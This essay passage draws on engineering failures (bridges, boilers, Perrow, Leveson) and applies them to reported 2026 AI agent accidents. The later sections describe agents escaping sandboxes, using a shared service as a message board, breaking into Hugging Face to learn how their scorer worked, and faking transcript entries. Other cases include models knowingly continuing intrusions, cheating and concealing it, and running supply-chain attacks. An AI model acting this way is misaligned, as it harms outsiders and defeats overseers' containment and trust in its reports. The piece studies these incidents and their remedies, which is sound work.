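Making a structure larger can eliminate its safety margin even if nothing else changes. If the safety factor starts at four, doubling the structure's size reduces it to two, and doubling the size again reduces it to one, at which point the structure is about to break.

In 1977 the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker published a study of famous bridge collapses. Discover's *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse Kind Of* lists five: the Dee in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940 and West Gate in 1970. Sibly found that large metal bridges failed as designers made such bridges longer or more slender, trusted their calculations more, or reduced the safety factor. Designers were usually doing several of these at once.

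The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State was very slender. Its main span was 2,800 feet long, but the girders that stiffened it were only 8 feet deep, a ratio of 350 to 1. The ratio for the Golden Gate Bridge, which had opened three years earlier, was 168 to 1. The Tacoma bridge bounced so noticeably in the wind that people nicknamed it Galloping Gertie. Engineers were still working on a remedy when it collapsed four months after opening.

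An independent inspector, Hutchinson, approved the Tay Bridge in Scotland in 1878 but wrote that he would like to see how it behaved in a high wind with a train crossing. The bridge fell in a gale the next year with a train on it, before he had observed it in those conditions.

The five collapses came 28 to 33 years apart. Henry Petroski, an engineer who wrote widely about failure, suggested that this is how long a new generation of engineers takes to replace the one that remembers the last collapse. Brady, in *The 30-year failure cycle*, asks whether the pattern could be a coincidence, and it may well be. According to *American Scientist*, Sibly was mainly trying to predict failures where designers extend an existing method to a new situation, so he did not take a random sample of collapses.

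The pattern has a poor record as a forecast. The Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters* reports that Petroski predicted a major cable-stayed bridge would fail around 2000. By 2004 he was offering footbridges as the latest example. The best-known, London's Millennium Bridge, swayed alarmingly in 2000 but did not collapse. When a 40-year-old highway bridge collapsed in Minneapolis in 2007, *Discover* suggested that the prediction had come true seven years late. The forecast is hard to prove wrong if any of these three kinds of bridge can fulfil it.

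Success could breed overconfidence even without a 30-year cycle. Petroski (1995), in *Case Histories and the Study of Structural Failures*, argues that engineers paid least attention to past failures during long periods of rapid progress, such as bridge building between the 1840s and the 1930s. Often there was no accident to notice until a whole bridge fell. Engineers then found the cause and corrected that type of bridge, but the lesson spread poorly to designers of the next type, who thought they had left the old problems behind.

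### Wildavsky's defence of taking risks

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made perhaps the fullest case for learning from accidents in *Searching for Safety* (1988), which compares two strategies. Anticipation means preventing errors in advance, usually through central regulation. Resilience means letting many people try things, finding out what goes wrong and recovering from it. He mocks extreme anticipation as "trial without error", since it forbids people to try anything they can't first show to be harmless.

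Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of the book, sets out its three premises:

- **Uncertainty.** Nobody can be certain what a new thing will do.
- **Connectedness.** The same object or action brings both safety and danger, so banning it to avoid the danger also gives up the safety.
- **Sacrifice.** A whole system stays stable only if some of its parts take risks and fail. A market can adapt because individual firms go bankrupt.

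Wildavsky concludes that anticipation is better only when people can predict what will happen and know what to do about it. France came close to meeting both conditions when it made its boiler rules of 1823, because it had foreign explosions to study and knew that thicker plates would help. If people lack either kind of knowledge, Wildavsky thinks a rule may do more harm than good, partly because it uses money that could have made people safer in other ways.

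Short objects that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms across society, when the people who suffer from an error are often not the people who profit from the trial. Wildavsky also assumes that companies' short-term interests will lead them towards safety, which Short says has seldom been true. The railway workers and American motorists discussed above are examples. Above all, trial and error cannot repair irreversible harm.

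Wildavsky had accepted part of that last point ten years earlier. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that when a small error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. Days after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky defended his general view in a letter, *Trial Without Error*, arguing that such accidents showed that risk was part of life.

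The exception is hard to apply because somebody has to know beforehand which errors would be unrecoverable, and Wildavsky's first premise is that nobody can be sure what a new technology will do. He recommends resilience when knowledge is poor. That is reasonable for an espresso machine, whose worst accident is easy to imagine, but much less so when people disagree about how bad the worst accident could be.

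### Two conditions for safe trial and error

Morone and Woodhouse think trial and error works well if the effects of errors are "bearably mild" and people get understandable feedback fairly soon.

Pesticides show how much trial and error depends on feedback. Soon after American farmers began using inorganic pesticides in the 1870s, beekeepers noticed their bees dying. Entomologists enclosed a tree and its bees in netting, sprayed it as usual and found that a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s advisers were telling farmers to wait until the blossom was over, and orchardists quickly agreed, since they needed the bees. But arsenic from the sprays was building up in the soil, where nobody could see it. By the 1920s the soil in some orchards contained as much as 600 parts per million, more than 40 times the natural level, and young trees were hard to keep alive.

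When a technology fails the test, Morone and Woodhouse advise changing the conditions so that people can still learn by trying. Their best example is research on recombinant DNA, in which biologists splice genes from one organism into another. In the mid-1970s, scientists feared that a dangerous microbe might escape. The US National Institutes of Health prohibited six classes of experiments and required stricter containment for riskier work among the rest, which kept any error small. Researchers then tested the worst cases they could think of, which provided feedback early. As the results were reassuring, the agency relaxed the rules step by step.

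The obvious objection is that the technologies in their book may have avoided catastrophe by luck. A short record says little about rare disasters. The safety goal that American nuclear regulators proposed in 1982 implied, for a typical plant, that an accident killing 100 people should happen no more than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. Over 20 years, 100 reactors would on average have

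100 × 20 / 1,000,000 = 0.002

such accidents. If the reactors were a hundred times more dangerous than the goal allowed, the figure would still be only 0.2, so a clean record would be likely either way. Lowrance, in *And Grappling With Its Risks*, sets the book's cheerful question against the events of 1986, which included Chernobyl as well as *Challenger*.

Morone and Woodhouse concede that luck played a part and that some harm may still come, but reply that they also examined how the precautions worked. The accident at Three Mile Island tested those precautions severely, with errors in design, maintenance and operation, yet people within 50 miles received on average less than 1 percent of a year's natural background radiation.

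That is a good answer about limiting harm but a weaker one about learning from earlier faults. A similar fault had occurred at another reactor, Davis-Besse, several years earlier, but regulators missed the warning among the thousands of reports they received. Many American reactors also differed in design, so a lesson from one did not always apply to another.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought some technologies would keep having serious accidents however hard people tried to learn from them. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that this happens in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex if its parts can interact in ways that operators neither expect nor immediately understand, and tightly coupled if one event quickly leads to the next, with little time to stop and think. Sooner or later, he argued, several small failures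 in such a system will combine into a large one that nobody foresaw. He called these accidents normal because they follow from how the system works, though they may be rare.

Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is one more part that can interact with the others. (The half-height gates on elevator shafts also caused accidents of their own.) Backups can also disappoint. Suppose that each of two O-rings in a joint fails once in 100 flights. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 flights. But if a tenth of each ring's failures come from a cause that affects both, the rate of double failure is at least

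0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001,

or once in 1,000 flights. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. *Challenger*'s two rings shared a badly designed joint and the same cold morning.

The main objection to Perrow is that some complicated organisations hardly ever fail. Morone and Woodhouse cite the political scientist Todd La Porte, who noted that air traffic control has come close to being error-free. They in effect defend Perrow by replying that air traffic control is an exception, because controllers have nearly complete information and only a limited number of things can go wrong. Pilots and controllers can also practise emergencies in simulators, where their errors don't hurt anyone.

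Another objection to Perrow is that neglect explains many disasters better than complexity does. In 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked poisonous gas that killed at least 2,000 people. The plant's cooling unit was off, the equipment for burning escaping gas was out of service, and the spare tank was full. Workers ignored the pressure gauges because the gauges malfunctioned so often. Ordinary maintenance could have fixed most of these problems. A defender of Perrow can reply that people will always neglect something, so a design that needs everyone to be careful all the time is a bad one.

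Even if Perrow is right, engineers can sometimes make a system simpler or limit the damage it can do. Morone and Woodhouse discuss reactors that would shut themselves down even if their control and cooling systems failed, though sceptics doubted that anyone could build them economically. Perrow's later book, *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), reviewed in *Risky business* in Issues in Science and Technology, is about making societies less vulnerable to disasters of every kind.

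### Six conditions for learning in time

Together, the theories and historical cases suggest six conditions for trial and error to produce safety. The harm must be visible and limited. Someone must be able to find the cause, and the design must change slowly enough for a remedy to be useful. The remedy must be affordable. Someone who loses heavily from accidents must be able to act, and someone must be able to compel the rest to act.

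In the table, "late" means that a condition was met only after the technology was in wide use. The entries are judgements, and some are close. For example, British railway companies paid compensation after accidents, but too little to give them much reason to act. The Shuttle and the bridges do not meet the first condition because the first serious harm was usually a disaster. The bridge entries cover the whole series of designs, because individual types did stay the same for years.

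Every remedy in the table was affordable, which may be another selection effect, because people tend to abandon technologies they can't afford to make safe. Only the airmail service, which had a single operator, had all six conditions early. Compulsion was late or missing in most of the other cases. The conditions come from these same cases, so the table can't prove that they are the right ones.

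| Case | Harm visible and limited | Cause can be found | Design holds still | Remedy affordable | Someone who pays can act | Someone can compel the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western steamboats | Present | Late | Present | Present | Present | Late (1852) |
| British factory boilers | Present | Late | Present | Present | Late (insurers, 1859) | Late (1902) |
| American factory boilers | Present | Late | Present | Present | Late (insurers, 1866) | Late (state laws after 1905) |
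| British railways: passengers | Present | Present | Present | Present | Absent | Late (1889) |
| British railways: shunters | Present | Present | Present | Present | Absent | Absent in 1889 |
| Elevator shaft doors | Present | Present | Present | Present | Absent | Late (city and state rules) |
| US airmail | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| American motor cars | Present | Late | Present | Present | Absent | Late (1966) |
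| Space Shuttle | Absent | Present | Present | Present | Present | Absent |
| Large bridges | Absent | Late (after a collapse) | Absent | Present | Present | Present (British railway bridges) |

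## Are AI agent accidents noticed, investigated and published?

The serious agent accidents of 2026 became known, but often weeks or months late, and outsiders could investigate them only if the developer agreed. In the best-documented case, OpenAI took nine days to connect its own agents with a break-in that the victim had already discovered. In other cases, the victims didn't know until the developer told them. The companies then published a good deal of information, and one company's disclosure led another to check its own records, though most of this was voluntary.

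Accidents are easiest to notice when they hurt the person using the agent. Jason Lemkin was working on his database when Replit's agent deleted it in 2025, so he soon found out. The agents in the 2026 accidents harmed strangers who didn't know an agent was involved.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The agents ran in sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. But they all fetched software through the same internal service, and they found ways to use it to exchange messages and reach the internet. The technical report OpenAI published in August shows how many warnings its staff had.

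- **May.** Agents in training began leaving notes for one another in the shared service. Around 26 May an internal team saw this happening and also saw agents on the internet without permission.
- **27 June.** A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- **5 July.** After the service crashed, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt it, told its maker about the flaw and restarted the tests on 7 July.
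- **8 July.** Agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

People noticed several of these precursors. Staff repaired the flaw they found in July, but OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not realise how significant the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed some signs and failed to act on others.

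Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but that the company did not know which model was behind it. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement. It had also tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used a freely downloadable model on its own computers.

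OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff to their own agents, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files. Staff asked Hugging Face to cancel these credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this was how OpenAI found out that it was responsible. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on 21 July.

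Finding the connection took some luck. The alert of 19 July came from agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI says those agents had no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Without that second attack, or without Hugging Face's own investigation, the connection might have taken much longer to find.

### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited the research groups METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. On 26 August the two groups published 91 pages and OpenAI published 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

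The outside report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. It also gives the best explanation of why they attacked. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be hacked in the way the task requires. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they worked out the secret codes that would prove success. But they expected the automatic scorer to read the record of their work and reject a code obtained the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

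OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have passed with the codes they already had. This was large-scale reward hacking. The agents' written reasoning shows that they joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task. Security alerts alone could hardly have revealed their motive.

The investigators had valuable access, but OpenAI set many of the limits on it. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, where they interviewed nine of its researchers. OpenAI chose the dates they would examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI added. The agreement excluded the events in May, the company's safeguards, its response and how training had produced the behaviour. So METR did not assess OpenAI's claim that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

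OpenAI also supplied the evidence. It searched for signs of intrusion to choose the first 285 or so transcripts, which are step-by-step records of the agents' actions and reasoning. When the investigators pointed out gaps, it supplied more, for a total of about 1,300. After the attack, OpenAI had sensibly cut off access to the model responsible for most of it, so the investigators could not run the model to test whether it would do the same thing again.

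At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, contained entries that agents had faked. All the fakes the investigators found were small experiments, but more skilful ones would have been harder to spot. The transcripts were also far too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. METR also could not rule out that the agents doing the reading had lied.

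OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report beyond the terms of the engagement. METR says nothing important was removed without a note in the text. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some wording decisions, though not its main conclusions. Britain's railway inspectors did not have this problem because they could investigate an accident without the company's consent.

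### Accidents the victims had not noticed

OpenAI's announcement led its competitor Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review began on 23 July and had found three break-ins at real organisations by the next day. The earliest was in April. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the break-ins.

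The immediate cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. In the most serious case, Claude got into a company's database and accessed several hundred rows of real data. It eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on. In another case, a newer model stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

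Anthropic considers these accidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It is judging its own models, one of which knowingly continued. When it published, Anthropic was discussing an outside review in which METR would see all the transcripts and be able to query the models. METR could not query the main model at OpenAI.

In an Australian case, OpenAI took much longer to tell the victim after discovering the breach. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It then took another 29 days to tell the government.

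OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, but should have shared its early findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

The government was slow as well. OpenAI emailed an address for security tips from the public, and staff opened the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, but the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials did not hear of it until nine days after the email. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complains of OpenAI's delay and says an investigation will also examine why government systems missed the breach.

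| Accident | Began | Who detected it | Developer knew its agents were involved | Victim told | Public learned of the agents' role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | From April | Anthropic | 24 July | 27 July (two of three reached) | 30 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |

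Publication did help companies learn from one another. Anthropic searched because OpenAI had published, and OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach in a review that followed the Hugging Face break-in. But the searches also show that an agent can break into a computer without its developer or the computer's owner noticing for months. There may well be other break-ins that nobody has found.

### Rates and missing denominators

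The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published one of the few figures that show how often agents misbehave relative to how much they are run. In July 2026 it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to help persuade the maintainer, who refused. AISI's general security monitoring detected suspicious traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour.

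The share of runs with unsanctioned actions was

10 / 122 ≈ 8.2 percent,

but it varied greatly between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 43 runs it took part in, or 21 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for one of 35, or 3 percent, and the other five models for none of 44. The overall figure therefore depends on how often AISI happened to use each model.

Even the 21 percent is uncertain. The usual 95 percent confidence interval would be about 11 to 35 percent, but it assumes that the 43 runs were independent. They were not, because one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used. Counting actions instead of runs makes the dependence worse, since most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

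The figure is also weak evidence about ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and mistakes in some instructions made the task look impossible without breaking the rules. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, so 8.2 percent is mostly a rate of near misses, not accidents. The figure is more useful as a baseline, because AISI could run the same test on a later model to see whether the behaviour had become rarer under those conditions.

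Anthropic's review gives a much lower figure. Its three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006 in which Claude could have obtained internet access:

6 / 141,006 ≈ 0.004 percent,

or about one run in 23,500. That is roughly 1,900 times lower than AISI's figure, but Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organisations, while AISI counted any unsanctioned action against outsiders. Every AISI run had open internet access, whereas most of Anthropic's test environments were supposed to be sealed. The gap tells us almost nothing about whose agents are safer.

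For the Hugging Face attack, METR says only that OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents. The 700 attackers would be 3.5 percent of 20,000 agents or 0.8 percent of 90,000. Even if the exact total were known, the 700 took part in one joint attack, so they can't be counted as 700 separate accidents.

The "billions" of runs in OpenAI's later review are no better as a denominator unless we know how many could reach the internet and how many accidents the review found. Neither company's incident report gives the number of customer runs, which we would need to judge everyday safety. A useful count would separate runs by model, task and level of access, and show how many had been checked. It would also need to include how long runs lasted, since an agent has more opportunities to cause harm in three days than in five minutes.

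### What the law makes developers report

Three laws require reports from the companies that build the most powerful models. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | What developers must report | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
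| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
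| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents, defined much as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

A voluntary EU code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds reporting deadlines to the Act. Developers have two days to file an initial report on a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The Hugging Face break-in seems to fall under the five-day deadline, but the main model was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release, so it is debatable whether the rules covered it.

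California's definition is narrower. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls can count even if no one is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The agents at OpenAI tampered with their own records, so lawyers could argue over whether that case counts. The Medicare breach and Anthropic's three break-ins probably fall outside the definition.

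California lets AI developers keep many precursors to serious accidents private, which is a weakness if small accidents are supposed to teach people how to prevent large ones. Britain's 1882 law, by contrast, required reports of boiler explosions even when nobody was hurt.

The deadlines also start only once a developer knows about an incident. A 15-day limit would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach. If the law had covered the case, the limit could have roughly halved the 29 days that followed, but the report would have gone to an office in California, not to the Australian government. California exempts the reports from its public records law and plans to publish only an anonymised yearly summary. Officials may learn from the reports, but other developers will learn much less than they did from OpenAI's and Anthropic's public accounts.

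### Public databases and proposals for an investigator

Public databases make known incidents easier to find. The best-known ones rely heavily on news reports, including the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. One of the monitor's entries, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), has an AI-written summary and is dated 1 September, a month after Anthropic's disclosure. The entry correctly names misconfigured test environments as the cause but contains no new investigation.

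A database of this kind can't include accidents that nobody has made public, and its totals rise when journalists take more interest. It also doesn't measure exposure. METR has compiled its own list of 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The list is good evidence that the Hugging Face attack was not a freak event, but many of the 44 cases may have hurt nobody, and the list can't show whether such cases are becoming more common per run.

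METR wants developers to track incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. These researchers would be able to run the models and analyse the training data. This would fill the largest gaps in the Hugging Face inquiry, but it would still need the developer's consent unless a law required it.

A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for restrictive terms and asked for the same access and editorial independence that US air accident investigators have. If companies refused, the reader wanted a law to compel them after sufficiently severe incidents.

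The case for compelling companies to cooperate with investigators is strong when an agent harms outsiders. Hugging Face could study the attack on its own computers but could not see the agents' reasoning, and Australia depended on OpenAI even to learn that a breach had occurred. An investigator with legal powers could choose its own questions and would not have to worry about being invited back.

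The voluntary inquiry was quick, reporting 37 days after OpenAI made the connection, while inquiries into major air crashes often take a year or more. Developers might also write less down, or look less hard for old accidents, if every discovery led to a compulsory inquiry. Aviation deals with a similar problem through a separate, confidential system for near misses. Governments could do the same for AI and reserve compulsory investigations for serious accidents. Investigators would still need people who understand the models, and many of them work for the developers.

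Australia set up a taskforce and a rapid review after the Medicare breach, and its government plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. Much of the public timeline comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released on 23 November because Senator Fatima Payman had asked for them.

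## Can the causes of agent accidents be found and fixed for good?

Developers can fix some causes for good, such as wrong permissions or missing backups, because they understand them. They understand much less about the habits a model acquires in training, and a fix that works on one model may not work on the next. The computer scientist Nancy Leveson described a similar problem in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1992). She compared the software of her day with early steam boilers, whose makers fitted safety devices before they knew why boilers exploded.

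### Leveson's comparison with steam

James Watt's engines used steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch, and he opposed higher pressures because he expected explosions. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines. In Leveson's account, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021), the engines improved faster than the boilers that supplied them. Engineers added safety valves and fusible plugs, but the number of explosions kept rising, partly because they did not understand what went on inside a boiler. They had also assumed that operators would be careful and competent, but many had little training and could get more work done by overriding the safety devices.

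Leveson saw similar mistakes in software. The makers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, left out the usual hardware interlocks because they trusted the software to do the same job. Between 1985 and 1987 the machine had seven accidents involving massive overdoses, and the company finally added hardware safety devices. Aircraft makers relied on having separate teams write several versions of a program, with the computer following the majority. This works only if the versions fail independently, and experiments had cast doubt on that.

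Her advice was mostly practical:

- Start with simple systems and add complexity slowly. She approved of a Canadian reactor's shutdown program, which had about 6,000 lines, and worried about a British one with 100,000.
- Keep backups that do not depend on the software.
- Find out by experiment whether a safety method works before making it compulsory.
- Remove a hazard where possible, instead of relying on a device to catch it. Against fire, this means using materials that don't burn as well as installing sprinklers.

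She accepted that engineers learn by trial and error, but called it "a very slow way to accumulate knowledge".

In her history of American steamboats, she relied largely on John Burke and did not allow for the growth of traffic when she discussed the number of explosions. Figures from Langlois and colleagues suggest that craftsmen could make boilers safer without a full theory, though not fast enough to keep yearly deaths from rising.

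The comparison fits some parts of an AI agent better than others. The permissions, backups and sandboxes around an agent are ordinary software, which people can inspect and correct. But developers produce the model's behaviour by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers score well, so when it misbehaves there is no faulty line of code to find.

### Mistakes in the setup

Replit responded to the deletion of its database by keeping test databases separate from live ones. In AISI's hacking tests of July 2026, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, and the causes were similarly ordinary. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools and work more as a human attacker would. According to OpenAI, the instructions covered which simulated networks the agents could attack but not how they could use the internet, and AISI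 named this gap as a possible contributing cause. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters against hacking attacked real targets.

The remedies followed within months. OpenAI said it would review its procedures for tests by outsiders, CyberScoop reported. On 1 October, AISI published an update on its security changes and its remaining work.

A later mistake tested the changes. In December AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router let the models fake connections from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking in. But Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying that the internet was off in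 every run. The mistake made the simulation easier than AISI intended but did not give the agents a way to reach outsiders.

Cutting off the agents' internet access is the kind of remedy Leveson recommended. People will go on misconfiguring routers, and clearer instructions help only if the agent obeys them. Cutting off access removes the hazard even when somebody makes a mistake, provided the agent can't break out. But it also stops the agents from downloading tools as a real attacker would.

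### Habits learned in training

Reward hacking probably comes from how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. If the model cheats and the scorer misses it, training strengthens the cheating too. This explains how the behavior could arise, but not which tasks produced it in a particular model or what that model will do in a new situation.

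AISI reports that every model it had tested for cheating tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released on 3 September, attributes misbehaviour in coding to overeagerness to finish the task and a tendency to assume that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. This describes the behaviour well but only partly explains it. Steamboat engineers similarly knew that low water was dangerous but only partly understood why.

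Developers can still try to train a habit away. During Astra's training, OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions wherever they came up. To check whether this worked, it built a test based on the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and hid a second copy of the secret code in a nearby system that the agent had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, mounted a substantial attack on this decoy in 55.4 percent of runs. Astra never did, even though it solved the assigned task honestly in only 1.3 percent of runs.

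OpenAI says it did not train Astra on decoys resembling this test, so the result is some evidence that what Astra learned carried over to a new situation. The result came less than eight weeks after the break-in, which is very fast compared with the fixes for boilers and railway brakes. But railway engineers knew exactly why an automatic brake would stop a runaway carriage, whereas OpenAI had changed several parts of its training, from the data to the grading, and the comparison can't show which change helped.

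### Can AI systems find the remedies?

Finding remedies may also become faster. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this work to AI agents. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and reward hacking, and a small, freely available model for each. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train the small model for about half an hour, and check its scores on three to five tests.

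For each test, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 0.5 of the gap on two tests but only 0.02 on a third, its mean is

(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02)^(1/3) ≈ 0.17,

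compared with an ordinary average of 0.34. An agent therefore gained little by neglecting one of the tests. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

For all ten problems, the leading method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements also held on models up to 4.7 times larger and in nearly all of the simulated conversations used as a further check. On the seven problems for which experienced human researchers had proposed ideas, the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea. The comparison was uneven because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150.

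In a test closer to real development, Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on an audit covering all ten problems, while the released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72 percent.

These are good results for known problems, but some were modest. In two runs on flattery, the full system closed only 23 and 29 percent of the gap. Training against a single test did not improve results on other tests, which matters because an accident may at first provide only one example to train against. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a model may well go through before its release. The method also can't be used on a problem that nobody knows how to measure.

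The researchers also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Mostly the agents resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, but some disguised a forbidden plan. The monitor that looked for cheating ran on Opus 4.8, as the agents did, so it may have shared their blind spots. Leveson objected to programs that vote for much the same reason.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that when research is harder to check, automated work could contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers could then wrongly believe they have made the next model safe. Chen and colleagues partly avoided this danger by choosing problems with ready-made tests.

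### Was Astra safer than the model before it?

OpenAI's own tests mostly suggest that it was. The figures below come from tests run without OpenAI's usual outer safeguards, except for the coding tasks, which OpenAI ran in a simulation of its own staff's work.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a warning or restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
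| The same, with rules on when to ask the user first | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Seriously misbehaved in simulated coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The rules on asking first helped Sol much more than Astra, which already behaved better without them. In the coding simulation, monitors flagged 73 serious cases for Sol and 34 for Astra in the same 54,218 tasks. If use grew by a factor of

73 / 34 ≈ 2.1,

the number of serious cases would be back where it started. Astra also searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did.

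AISI got the opposite result in a test based on attacks that agents had made on real software projects. The test simulated a difficult hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that others install, in 29.2 percent of runs. Sol did so in 6.3 percent, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. The targets were outside the scope of the task, and AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks.

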